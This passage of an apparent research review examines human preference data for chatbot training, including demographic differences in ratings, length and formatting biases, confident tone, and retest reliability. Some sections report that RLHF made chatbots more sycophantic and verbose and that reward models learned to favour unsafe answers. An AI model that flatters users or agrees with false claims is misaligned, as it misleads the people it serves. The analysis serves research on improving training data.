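Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in HUMAINE, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 chatbots. Petrova and colleagues conclude that age divides people more than ethnicity or politics. On average, a chatbot's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. It came fifth among Americans over 55 and tenth among Britons over 55.

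Chatbots' ranks can vary between groups even when the groups have the same preferences, because each group's results contain sampling error. HUMAINE had between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons per group. With 2,200 comparisons, each of the 28 chatbots appears about 157 times, and its win rate has a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points. If the true win rates were spread evenly from 30% to 70%, neighbouring chatbots would be only 1.5 points apart. Chance alone would then move chatbots an average of about two places from their true ranks in each group's ranking. If the win rates ran from 20% to 80%, they would move about one and a half places on average.

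Partial pooling reduces this noise, so the calculation gives only a rough upper limit for HUMAINE. Still, it makes the shifts of 1.3 and 1.5 places weak evidence of real differences by ethnicity or politics. The larger shift for age is better evidence, particularly as Magistral fell with age in both countries. But subtracting 1.3 from 2.8 would not give the real effect of age. The model pools groups less when they seem to differ more, so it probably leaves more noise in the age rankings than in those for ethnicity or politics.

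A proper baseline would be the average shift after shuffling the age labels among participants and refitting the model. Petrova and colleagues report no such test, but they have published their data, so others could run it. Reporting differences in win rates as well as ranks would also help, because many of the lower-ranked chatbots were statistically indistinguishable, and a trivial change in win rate can move one of them several places.

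*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses a later, larger release of HUMAINE, with 174,000 votes on 33 models. In the subset it analyses by ethnicity, which covers 15 models, the largest group cast 14,266 votes and the smallest 1,392. The standard errors for the smallest group are therefore about three times as large as those for the largest.

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow all work for Prolific, the company through which they recruited the participants. Prolific sells researchers access to people with chosen demographic characteristics, so it benefits from a finding that such characteristics matter. The finding could still be correct, but this is a good reason for someone else to run the shuffling test.

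### When groups ask different questions

Two groups can have identical preferences and still make different choices overall if they use a chatbot for different things. Suppose that people in both groups prefer the shorter answer on 80% of coding questions and 40% of advice questions. Group 1 asks mostly about coding and group 2 mostly for advice:

| | Coding questions | Advice questions | Prefers the shorter answer overall |
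|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 75% | 25% | 70% |
| Group 2 | 25% | 75% | 50% |

The 20-point gap comes entirely from confounding by question type, which affects the choice and also differs between the groups. A larger sample would only measure the misleading gap more precisely.

An analyst who knows the type of each question can compare the groups on coding and advice separately, or give both groups the same mix. If half of each group's questions are about coding and half are about advice, both groups prefer the shorter answer 60% of the time. A regression with a term for question type makes a similar correction. These corrections can fail if the categories are too broad, since under "coding" one group may ask for a line of code and the other for an explanation. The most reliable safeguard is to have everyone judge the same items, as in DICES and part of Community Alignment.

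Whether to correct for differences in the questions the groups ask depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to know if the groups have different tastes should make the correction. A developer choosing a chatbot for group 2 should probably not make it, because that group will ask for more advice.

Preferences can change with the subject of a conversation. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed PRISM, in which participants wrote their own prompts. A one-standard-deviation increase in an answer's length was associated with a rating about 5.6 points higher on the 100-point scale. The effect was about 1.7 points larger in conversations about controversial subjects, and it also grew with the length of the prompt. A group that raised more controversial subjects would therefore seem to prefer long answers more strongly.

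HUMAINE's participants also chose their own topics. A language model classified 71.5% of the conversations as information seeking and 10.5% as personal advice. The most common subjects were health (12.9%), sport (8.8%) and technology (8.1%). Petrova and colleagues do not break these figures down by age. If younger people asked more about technology and older people more about health, a chatbot that is better at technology would rank higher among the young even if age had no effect on taste. The difference between age groups in HUMAINE may be real, but it could reflect the topics people chose as well as their tastes.

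### When a question means different things

Groups can rate the same replies differently because they interpret the question differently, as with the two readings of "helpful" that Ghafouri and colleagues describe. A group rating how informative a message is might give a kind message with few facts 40 out of 100, while a group rating how supportive it is might give it 80, even though both agree that it is kind and has few facts.

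To compare ratings between groups, the question or scale must mean the same thing to every group, a condition called measurement invariance. More exactly, two people who see the same amount of the quality being rated in a reply should have the same chance of giving each rating, whichever group they belong to.

The standard test requires several questions about the same quality. The analyst first fits a model in which every question works identically in both groups, then lets one question work differently and checks whether the fit improves by more than chance would explain. *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026) applies this test to a survey about AI agents in online dating. Two of the survey's seven questions worked differently in English than in the other language. Allowing those two questions to differ barely changed the main results.

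The test cannot detect a shift that affects every question equally, because that looks the same as a real difference between the groups. It also requires more than one question, and many preference datasets record only which answer people judged better. Participants in PRISM and HUMAINE answered questions about several qualities, so researchers could test at least some of those questions. HUMAINE's four narrower scales come from a pilot study with 514 Americans, and Petrova and colleagues don't describe any test of whether the scales mean the same thing to each age group or in Britain.

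People who understand a question the same way may also use the rating scale differently. Some give high ratings to everything, and others prefer the ends of the scale. *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) checks for both habits by comparing each participant's average rating and share of extreme ratings across cultures. It then repeats the analysis after subtracting each person's average rating and dividing by the spread of their ratings. This removes the habits, but also any real difference in how much the groups liked the material overall. Asking people to choose between two answers avoids most of the problem because only the order counts, but allowing ties brings some of it back. In HUMAINE, the tie rate rose from 9.7% among people under 35 to 12.5% among those over 55, who may have seen less difference between the chatbots or been more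 willing to call a tie.

Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, warn that correcting for each rater's average and spread is often too simple. They propose checking how ratings respond to the severity of a reply. A rater does well if higher ratings go with a greater chance that the reply is really harmful, and if harmful replies usually get higher ratings than harmless ones. A group that gives low ratings throughout can still do well, which would point to a different use of the scale rather than different values. But the check relies on either trained raters or the rest of the crowd to decide which replies are harmful, so a group with sincerely different views about harm would score badly and look inattentive.

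### Offensive comments in 21 countries

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, made a partial check of this kind in a much wider set of countries. They recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions to judge how offensive 4,554 English-language social media comments were. Each participant saw 40 comments, including five attention checks, and at least three people from every region rated each comment. Half the participants received a definition of "extremely offensive", and the rest relied on their own understanding.

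Average offensiveness ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4, were lowest in Oceania and the Sinosphere (a region that includes China, Japan and Vietnam), at 0.80, and highest in Latin America (1.13) and Arab countries (1.19). Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly, and adjusting for age, gender or social status did not remove the differences. Giving raters a definition of "offensive" narrowed the differences somewhat. The F statistic, which measures how large regional differences are relative to noise, was 18.95 without the definition and 15.22 with it. Different ideas of what "offensive" means may therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. This is not a full test, because people can also interpret the definition differently.

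China had the lowest average, below 0.6, but over two-thirds of its participants were aged 30 to 50, compared with less than half in every other country. The regional differences remained when the researchers left China out. All participants had to read and write English well, which is unusual in many of these countries and may make the regions look more alike than they are.

Prabhakaran and colleagues applied their group association index to the same ratings. The index was significantly above 1 for Sub-Saharan Africa (1.36), North America (1.31) and Western Europe (1.22) after correction for multiple comparisons. It was 1.00 for the Sinosphere, whose members agreed with each other no more than with outsiders. People over 50 in that region had an index of 2.2, but this ratio (0.137 divided by 0.061) is unstable because its denominator is so small.

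Davani and colleagues then tested whether moral values explained the regional differences. Participants had completed a 36-statement questionnaire on six moral concerns, including Care (avoiding harm to others) and Purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual degradation). The researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between region and ratings a third variable explains. Care and Purity were both statistically significant mediators, but the estimated sizes of their effects were only 0.034 and 0.007 points on the rating scale. The study also cannot establish that values cause the ratings, because people answered the questionnaire after rating the comments, and something else, such as religious upbringing, could affect both.

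Personal values predicted ratings within countries as well. Someone who scored one point above their country's average on Care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. The estimated effect of the country's own average was larger, at 0.27 points, but it was much less certain because there were only 21 countries, and it was not statistically significant. Davani and colleagues conclude that individual values matter more, but a fairer reading is that the study measured the individual effect much more precisely than the country effect.

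### How much a group label says about one person

A real difference between groups can still predict little about any individual. In the offensiveness study, differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, differences between countries for 2.9% and differences between regions for 0.7%. Opinion surveys often show a similar pattern. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles and about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks. Language models that imitated survey respondents exaggerated both links, with political views explaining between 60% and 69% of the variation in their answers about gender roles. Developers who ask a model to answer as members of different groups will therefore tend to get stereotyped answers.

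Predicting individual preferences is a stricter test of how useful group labels are. Chen and colleagues trained a model on data from some PRISM participants and used it to predict which of two replies other participants would rate higher. Without any personal information, the model was right 65.8% of the time. Adding demographics and experience with chatbots lowered its accuracy by 0.55 percentage points. Extra information can reduce accuracy when the model learns chance patterns in small groups that don't hold for new people. Improving the general model without personal information raised accuracy by 1.11 percentage points.

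Work on judgements of toxic and other subjective texts has produced similar results. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) reports that adding model components for each demographic group did not significantly improve predictions of individual raters. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring what one person will do from a group average. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found no significant benefit from using age, gender, race and education, but a relatively large one from training on each person's own ratings. By contrast, Chen and colleagues gained almost nothing from personal histories in PRISM, where the typical participant had only six conversations. The amount of data per person may explain the contrast, though the tasks also differ.

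Small differences between groups can matter a great deal for training. Suppose that 55% of one group prefers answer A and 55% of another, equally large group prefers B. Group membership explains only 1% of the variation in choices. A reward model fitted to the first group would score A 0.2 points above B, and one fitted to the second would score it 0.2 points below. If the original chatbot is equally likely to give either answer and the penalty for moving away from it has a weight (β) of 0.1, RLHF would produce a chatbot that gives answer A 88% of the time with the first reward model and 12% of the time with the second.

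The average gap between two groups can also be small when they differ greatly on a few subjects. If they differ by 35 percentage points on 10 conversations out of 350, always in the same direction, and agree on the rest, the average gap is one point. The lynching conversation had a gap of about 35 points, which a developer who looked only at the average would miss.

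## Finding biases that most raters share

Comparing groups cannot reveal a bias that every group has. If older and younger raters both reward padding, their choices will look alike, and most of them will probably choose the same way when asked again. To find such a bias, researchers have to check which features are more common in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones.

Researchers can test a feature they already suspect, such as length, or have a program search the data for features that distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones. Both methods find features that raters reward, but these preferences are not necessarily biases, because raters may reward a feature for what it adds to an answer.

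### Length

The simplest test is to count how often the longer answer wins. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) did this for three datasets in *A Long Way to Go*. The longer answer won 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, where human raters compared answers to general questions, and 59.6% of the time on the technical forum Stack Exchange, where users' votes decided the winner. The third dataset's figure of 63.1% is little evidence about human raters, because a program generated both the answers and the preferences. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, human raters chose the longer answer 60.2% of the time.

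Comparing average lengths can make raters' preference for longer answers look much smaller. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses, chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. Raters may have cared less about length there, but a few very long rejected answers can also offset many pairs in which the chosen answer was slightly longer.

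A modest bias in the data can have a large effect on training. When Singhal and colleagues trained a model with RLHF on the WebGPT choices, its average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). Improvement among answers of similar length accounted for only 2% of the total gain in reward.

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by length. AI judges preferred the resulting chatbot to the original 56% of the time, compared with 58% for normal RLHF. Any preference the judges have for long answers can't fully explain this result, because taking the longest of eight answers from the original model produced longer text than training with the formula did, but won only 48% of the time.

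### Why length is hard to classify

Singhal and colleagues accept that rewarding length may be legitimate, because longer answers often contain more information. If one answer about a medicine lists three side effects and another lists only one, the first will probably be longer, and a rater who prefers it isn't showing a bias.

A regression can try to separate the two explanations. In the usual version, an answer's Bradley-Terry score is a weighted sum of its features:

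score = w₁ × length + w₂ × confidence + w₃ × agreement with the user + …

The program finds the weights that best fit the raters' choices. Each weight estimates the effect of one feature when the others are equal. But if the regression includes length and has no good measure of content, the weight on length will include the value raters placed on the two extra side effects. If the regression leaves length out, the weights on other features that tend to come with long answers, such as lists, will include the effect of length.

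Singhal and colleagues also tried removing comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. The reward model's accuracy on WebGPT fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing. Some of the drop may be due to having less training data. The rest may be because the reward model had previously learned little except length, or because the balancing removed real information about quality that correlated with length.

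### Editing one feature at a time

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by changing an answer and keeping everything else the same. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features this way: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and excessive agreement with the user. Their procedure had three steps:

1. A language model rewrites an answer to contain more of the feature.
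2. The model rewrites that version again to take the feature back out.
3. Three people compare the two rewritten versions, and the majority decides.

Rewriting tends to change other things too, such as the polish of the prose. The second step removes much of that difference by comparing two rewritten versions.

People chose between 100 pairs for each of the five features, and there was little sign that they generally favored these features. The correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen averaged −0.12 for people, who slightly preferred the plainer version, and +0.36 for reward models.

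Formatting was the exception, because people preferred the version with a list about as often as the reward models did. In the reward models' training data, answers with a list also beat answers without one 65.5% of the time. Majority voting makes the preference in the experiment look stronger than it was in individual people. If each person has a 75% chance of picking the list, a majority of three will pick it 84% of the time.

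The edits also isolated each feature less cleanly than the method requires. In the example for length, a sentence on the benefits of exercise becomes a longer one that mentions jogging, 30 minutes a day and cortisol, so the edit adds jargon and facts as well as length. In the example for agreement, the edited answer calls the user's question "insightful" and the benefits of exercise "truly amazing". People may dislike flattery that crude but still respond to a subtler kind.

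### Confident tone

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They gave several models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously. One group of people then rated the answers' quality, another marked errors and a third rated how assertive the answers were. The researchers themselves also checked 300 answers for each type of error.

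Annotators missed some factual errors in every type of answer, but they missed more in the assertive ones. They also marked more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers counted fewer. Assertiveness had a 0.68 correlation with overall quality ratings, but this alone doesn't show that tone caused the high ratings, since people may also describe an answer as assertive because it is good.

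The study also suggests that a general impression of an answer affects judgements about its details. The researchers sometimes showed people an answer that a model had written to a different question. People marked these answers as containing more factual errors, although being irrelevant doesn't make an answer less true and the instructions told them to judge facts separately from the request.

The instructions changed the content of answers as well as their tone. Cautious answers were often shorter, and refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues excluded refusals from their main analysis but could not remove every other difference in content. Comparing the ratings with the researchers' own checks therefore gives better evidence than the raw ratings alone, because it accounts for how many errors each kind of answer actually had.

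### Agreement with the user

A sycophantic chatbot seeks approval in unwanted ways, especially by agreeing with users when it shouldn't. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause in HH. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, then used a regression to predict which answers raters chose. It was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a large reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

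In a second experiment, people compared a correction of a common misconception with a persuasive answer that endorsed it. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They could not look anything up and, as far as the researchers knew, did not hold the misconceptions. The experiment therefore measured how easily a persuasive argument for a falsehood can fool people, rather than how much they like being agreed with.

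Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with the user is often right. If a user says Paris is the capital of France, a good answer will not dispute it. They used an AI grader to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it, on a seven-step scale. The grader matched human labels on about 92% of 398 test examples. The table gives their results for three datasets, and its last column leaves out ties.

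| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable answer won, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Raters often preferred agreement most where it was appropriate. For valid factual claims, they chose the more agreeable answer 14 to 15 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one in both HH and Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 3.4 points in HH and −2.3 in Community Alignment, but 23.4 in Chatbot Arena. Some of these categories may be small, since the researchers included any with more than 100 comparisons. A gap based on 100 comparisons would have a standard error of about 7 points.

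These figures also aren't adjusted for length or quality, so if an agreeable answer won because it was better, the win still counts as a preference for agreement. The figures weaken the idea that raters everywhere reward flattery, but Chatbot Arena users do seem to have rewarded agreement with bad moral claims.

Tests of trained chatbots give more reason for concern. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on PRISM's preferences and invited 530 of the original participants back to try it. Training made the model more sycophantic, more verbose and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. The participants favoured these traits, at least in conversations lasting a few minutes.

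### Position on the screen

*PRIMEAPE* tested 12 AI judges for position bias by showing them each pair of answers in both orders. The judges both times chose whichever answer came first in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second in 4.2%.

There is much less evidence about position bias in human raters. Some analysts, including Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, shuffle the answers before working with a dataset, which removes any trace of the bias. In quizzes with shuffled options, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that people picked the first of four options 20.9% of the time, slightly less than the expected 25%. But people looking for the correct answer in a quiz may behave differently when comparing two long texts.

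Simulated people are a poor substitute for real ones. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each returning participant, it showed a stronger position bias than the participants did.

Raters may also respond to things outside the text. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, warns that faster replies may seem more fluent or reliable. Researchers can't check for this effect in a dataset that stores only the text of each answer.

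### Letting the features emerge from the data

All these tests depend on someone suspecting the right feature. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that needs no list of suspects:

1. **Subtract the answers.** A language model turns each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers representing its meaning. Subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's leaves a record of how the two differ.
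2. **Find recurring differences.** A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild each of these records from a few reusable parts, called features. Each dataset gets its own set of 32 features, and a typical pair of answers uses about four.
3. **Describe them in words.** GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep it only if the second model's labels match the feature better than chance would explain, after correcting for multiple tests.
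4. **Compare with the choices.** A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with the difference in word count held constant.

The first three steps don't use the raters' choices. They identify how the candidate answers differ, since the dataset can only reveal preferences about those differences.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to HH, PRISM, Community Alignment, LMArena (the newer name for Chatbot Arena), Reddit posts, PKU-SafeRLHF and Tulu 3. They left out questions with objectively correct answers. They measured how well the features predicted raters' preferences by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The features averaged 0.672 and an ordinary reward model 0.766, so the features achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

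They also used 5,000 choices from Community Alignment for which raters had written their reasons. At least one of the features active in a pair matched the rater's explanation 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for four features picked at random from the inactive ones.

### What raters reward in different datasets

Some preferences, such as those for direct answers and for lists over plain paragraphs, appear in many datasets, but most appear in only one or a few. The table shows how much some features change an answer's chance of winning.

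| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH | Complies with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 |
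| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

LMArena users voted against refusals, often choosing an answer with toxic content instead, while HH raters rejected answers that complied with violent or illegal requests. A developer who merges the two datasets is therefore training a model on contradictory preferences. Reddit users and HH raters favored a confident tone, but PRISM participants disfavored it and seem to have wanted several viewpoints on controversial subjects.

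Even when an average preference is strong, some raters may not share it. In Community Alignment, an answer written in paragraphs was 48 percentage points less likely to win than one with bullet points. Movva and colleagues let this effect vary between raters and estimated that 18% of raters preferred paragraphs.

Wedgwood and colleagues used the same kind of autoencoder to compare human choices with those of three AI judges. All three judges favoured answers built on concrete structures and measurable processes, while people leaned towards flexibility and uncertainty. The readable features predicted the judges' choices with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.66, compared with 0.81 to 0.84 for methods whose features mostly could not be described in words. A list of readable features can therefore miss much of what drives a choice.

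### Correlates, causes and 1,000 changed labels

The features in these studies correlate with raters' choices, but Movva and colleagues say they cannot be sure that any of them influenced anyone. Such correlations can be misleading. For example, raters probably rejected the sustainable options because they were irrelevant, not because the raters disliked environmentalism. When the researchers read the conversations, they found that these options mostly had nothing to do with what the user had asked, and 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

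A reward model trained on such data can still learn to give lower scores to environmental advice when that advice is appropriate. A feature that correlates with raters' choices can therefore damage training even if it played no part in their decisions.

The method can also identify individual records to correct. Movva and colleagues took the LMArena pairs in which one answer most clearly refused a harmful request and the other complied, and swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels. They trained a small reward model on the original data and another on the altered data, and tested both on RewardBench 2, where random choice would score 25%. The model trained on the original labels scored 8.9% on the safety questions, so it had learned to score unsafe answers higher. The model trained after 1,000 swaps scored 46.2%, with no clear change on other subjects such as mathematics.

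Because the researchers changed the labels directly, this experiment is good evidence that those labels caused much of the reward model's poor safety score. It does not show why people had voted that way. The new score is still below 50%. The swaps also replace users' choices with the ones the researchers thought they should have made, which not every developer will consider a correction.

### Removing one bias can strengthen another

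Another common fix keeps the labels unchanged and subtracts points from the reward model's score for an unwanted feature. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a reward model gives a cautious answer of 200 tokens a score of 5 and a confident answer of 150 tokens a score of 4.8. A penalty of one point per 100 tokens lowers these scores to 3 and 3.3, so training now favours the confident answer, even though the penalty applies only to length.

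Lamparth and colleagues tested this on a small Llama model with no length penalty, a moderate one and a strong one, and repeated each training run four times. The table compares no penalty with the strong penalty.

| | No penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expressed (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

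Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and sycophancy showed no clear change. RLHF without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the drop in trivia accuracy. The reason is less certain. Expressed confidence rose only slightly, and a model under pressure to be brief may get more trivia questions wrong simply because it leaves out useful steps or details.

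Ordinary tests can miss this kind of failure. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful repair from a harmful one, because a repair's effect also depends on the chatbot being trained. They recommend training a chatbot with the repaired reward model and checking its new answers for length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published repairs they surveyed provided enough evidence of this kind.

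One of those repairs adjusts scores to remove the link with length. It reduced the average correlation between length and reward across a whole benchmark from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four of the five reward models now tended to score shorter answers higher. In three of those four, this new link was stronger than the one the repair was meant to remove.

Bharadwaj and colleagues ran into a similar problem with a different fix. They added training pairs in which the rejected answer had extra jargon, padding or another unwanted feature. Across the five features, the share of pairs on which reward models disagreed with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. But that share rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user, because the reward models had not overvalued those two features before the fix.

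### Giving suspect choices less weight

A developer can also keep every choice but trust some of them less. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this with the reliability number that multiplies the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula. They call it rationality and set it for each choice instead of each rater:

rationality = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − d)))

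Here d is an AI judge's estimate of the probability that bias influenced the choice, θ is the value of d at which rationality falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. If k is 10 and θ is 0.5, a choice with a d of 0.1 has a rationality of 0.98, and one with a d of 0.9 has a rationality of 0.02.

The estimate depends on which answer the rater chose. In a well-known puzzle, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student concerned with social justice, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second, which cannot be more probable than the first. This method gives their choices almost no weight, and gives nearly full weight to those of someone who picks the first.

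Horter and colleagues tested the idea on about 29,000 questions covering 29 cognitive biases. Each question had a correct answer and a biased one, and three quarters of the artificial training labels favoured the biased answer. Before this training, the model answered correctly 42.4% of the time. Training it with the same rationality for every choice lowered that to about 1.7%, while training it with variable rationality raised it to 67.6%.

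The difference is so large because, when two answers have equal scores, each choice affects those scores in proportion to its rationality. In the example, the raters' three biased choices each have a rationality of 0.02, so their combined weight is 0.06, while the AI judge's one correct choice has a weight of 0.98.

The method therefore depends on how well the judge recognises each bias. For the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, the share of correct answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with fixed rationality. For the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time, the share was at most one point higher. Choosing k and θ and calibrating the judge also required some known correct answers.

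No human raters took part in this training, and every question had a correct answer to measure the judge against. Preference data mostly concern open-ended requests, which have no correct answer that could show whether a longer response won because it was better. AI judges may be at least as biased toward length as human raters, since those in *PRIMEAPE* chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time, more often than people did.

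## When the same rater gives different answers

A shared bias pushes most raters' choices in the same direction, so it shows up in the pooled data. Raters also contradict themselves, and this is much harder to see because few datasets ask anyone the same question twice. A contradiction can have at least three causes:

- A slip: the rater has a settled preference but records something else, perhaps after misreading an answer or clicking the wrong button.
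- A constructed preference: the rater has no ready-made view and forms one during the task, from whatever considerations come to mind.
- A non-attitude: the rater has no opinion at all and answers because the form requires it.

The cause of a rater's inconsistency matters because only slips average out. If raters share a preference and each slips on one choice in five, a majority of five raters will be right 94% of the time. Adding raters doesn't help if the wording of a question pushes them all the same way, or if they have no opinion.

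### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Both ideas come from research done decades before chatbots. The political scientist Philip Converse described non-attitudes in 1964, after comparing people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, people's earlier answers were poor predictors of their later ones. Converse concluded that many people had no stable opinion and had answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues add that people answer this way to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and that well-informed people also do it when a question is new to them.

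In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a different kind of instability in how people judge gambles. People often chose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the other bet. Someone with a fixed preference would favour the same bet by either method. Psychologists call this a preference reversal, and Slovic later argued that people often build their preferences when asked for them. A rater might similarly choose answer A in a direct comparison but give answer B the higher mark out of 100.

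Judging two concrete answers is usually easier than judging an abstract political question, so Converse's findings may not apply to most preference data. Ghafouri and colleagues expect more trouble with political neutrality, emotional support and harm, where a rater may never have thought about what a chatbot should do.

### What each test can detect

A repeat test asks the same question again in the same words. It detects instability of any kind but doesn't identify the cause. A rater without an opinion will choose between two answers at random, while one who forms a preference when asked may repeat it if the same considerations come to mind.

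A rewording test asks raters the same question again in different words. It can detect constructed preferences that depend on phrasing, but only if the researcher also runs a test that repeats the question with its original wording. If 20% of raters change their answer after a rewording and 18% change it when the wording stays the same, the rewording explains very little of the inconsistency. The direction of the changes also helps distinguish random mistakes from phrasing effects, because mistakes should go both ways, while a loaded phrase should move many raters the same way.

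An order test identifies raters who choose responses by their position, but none of the three tests detects a rater who consistently interprets a word such as "helpful" in an unusual way.

Ratings can depend on the wording of the instructions as well as the question. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites a study in which paraphrasing the instructions lowered agreement between raters from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.72, although the raters confirmed that both versions described the same task. Its own study of ten raters found a similar drop of 0.07. Both effects are modest, and they concern agreement between raters rather than how often any one rater changed their mind.

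### Ten people, three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports one of the few direct retests of choices between chatbot answers. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair drew on personal details about the participant. Participants could rate either answer as much better or slightly better, or rate the two as about the same.

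Ten participants returned three days later and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). Agreement was 74% when they had originally called an answer much better (34 of 46) and 59% when they had called it slightly better (17 of 29). Stronger preferences are plausibly more stable, but this sample is too small to establish that, since the 15-point difference has a standard error of about 11 points.

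A simple model converts retest agreement into an error rate. Suppose each choice goes against the rater's settled preference with probability e, independently of the other choice. The two choices agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

retest agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

If raters repeat their earlier answer 68% of the time, then e, the chance that a recorded choice differs from the rater's settled preference, is 20%, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A reward model that predicted every rater's settled preference perfectly would then match only 80% of their recorded choices.

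That 80% is a best case, because the calculation assumes that every comparison is equally prone to error. The same 68% would result if raters had firm preferences in 36% of comparisons and chose at random in the other 64%. A perfect reward model would then match all of the firm choices and half of the random ones, or 68% of the total. Asking raters a third time would not distinguish the two explanations, since under both they would give the same answer all three times in 52% of comparisons. Asking a fourth time barely helps, because the expected rate of four identical answers is 41% under the first explanation and 44% under the second.

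The 68% is uncertain. Treating the 75 comparisons as independent gives a 95% range of about 57% to 79%. Under the equal-error model, that corresponds to a ceiling between 69% and 88%. The true range is probably wider because only ten people took part. Raters who remembered their earlier choice may have repeated it, which would raise agreement. But the study also counted a move from "slightly better" to "about the same" as disagreement, although the rater had hardly changed their mind.

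Even a rough ceiling on accuracy changes how good a reward model looks. The paper's reward model correctly predicted 72.8% of the choices in which participants rated one answer much better. Retest agreement of 74% for such choices implies an error rate of about 15%, so the model's accuracy should be compared with a ceiling of at most about 85%, not 100%.

### Agreement with others and with oneself

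If two raters have identical preferences but each mistakenly picks the response they like less 20% of the time, they will agree with each other in 68% of comparisons, and each will agree with their own earlier choices equally often. A developer can therefore learn little from agreement between raters without comparing it with retest agreement, as Saravanan and colleagues do in their formula for lasting disagreement (τ).

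Suppose that different raters disagree in 40% of comparisons. If individual raters contradict themselves in 32%, τ is 0.16, and most of the apparent conflict comes from raters being inconsistent. If they contradict themselves in only 5%, τ is 0.70, and the raters want different things.

The ten-person retest cannot show how often different people disagree about the same pair of answers, because each participant judged answers to their own questions. To compare that disagreement with how often one person changes their judgement, a developer would need several people to judge the same pairs, and at least some of them to judge them twice.

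### Similar prompts in two datasets

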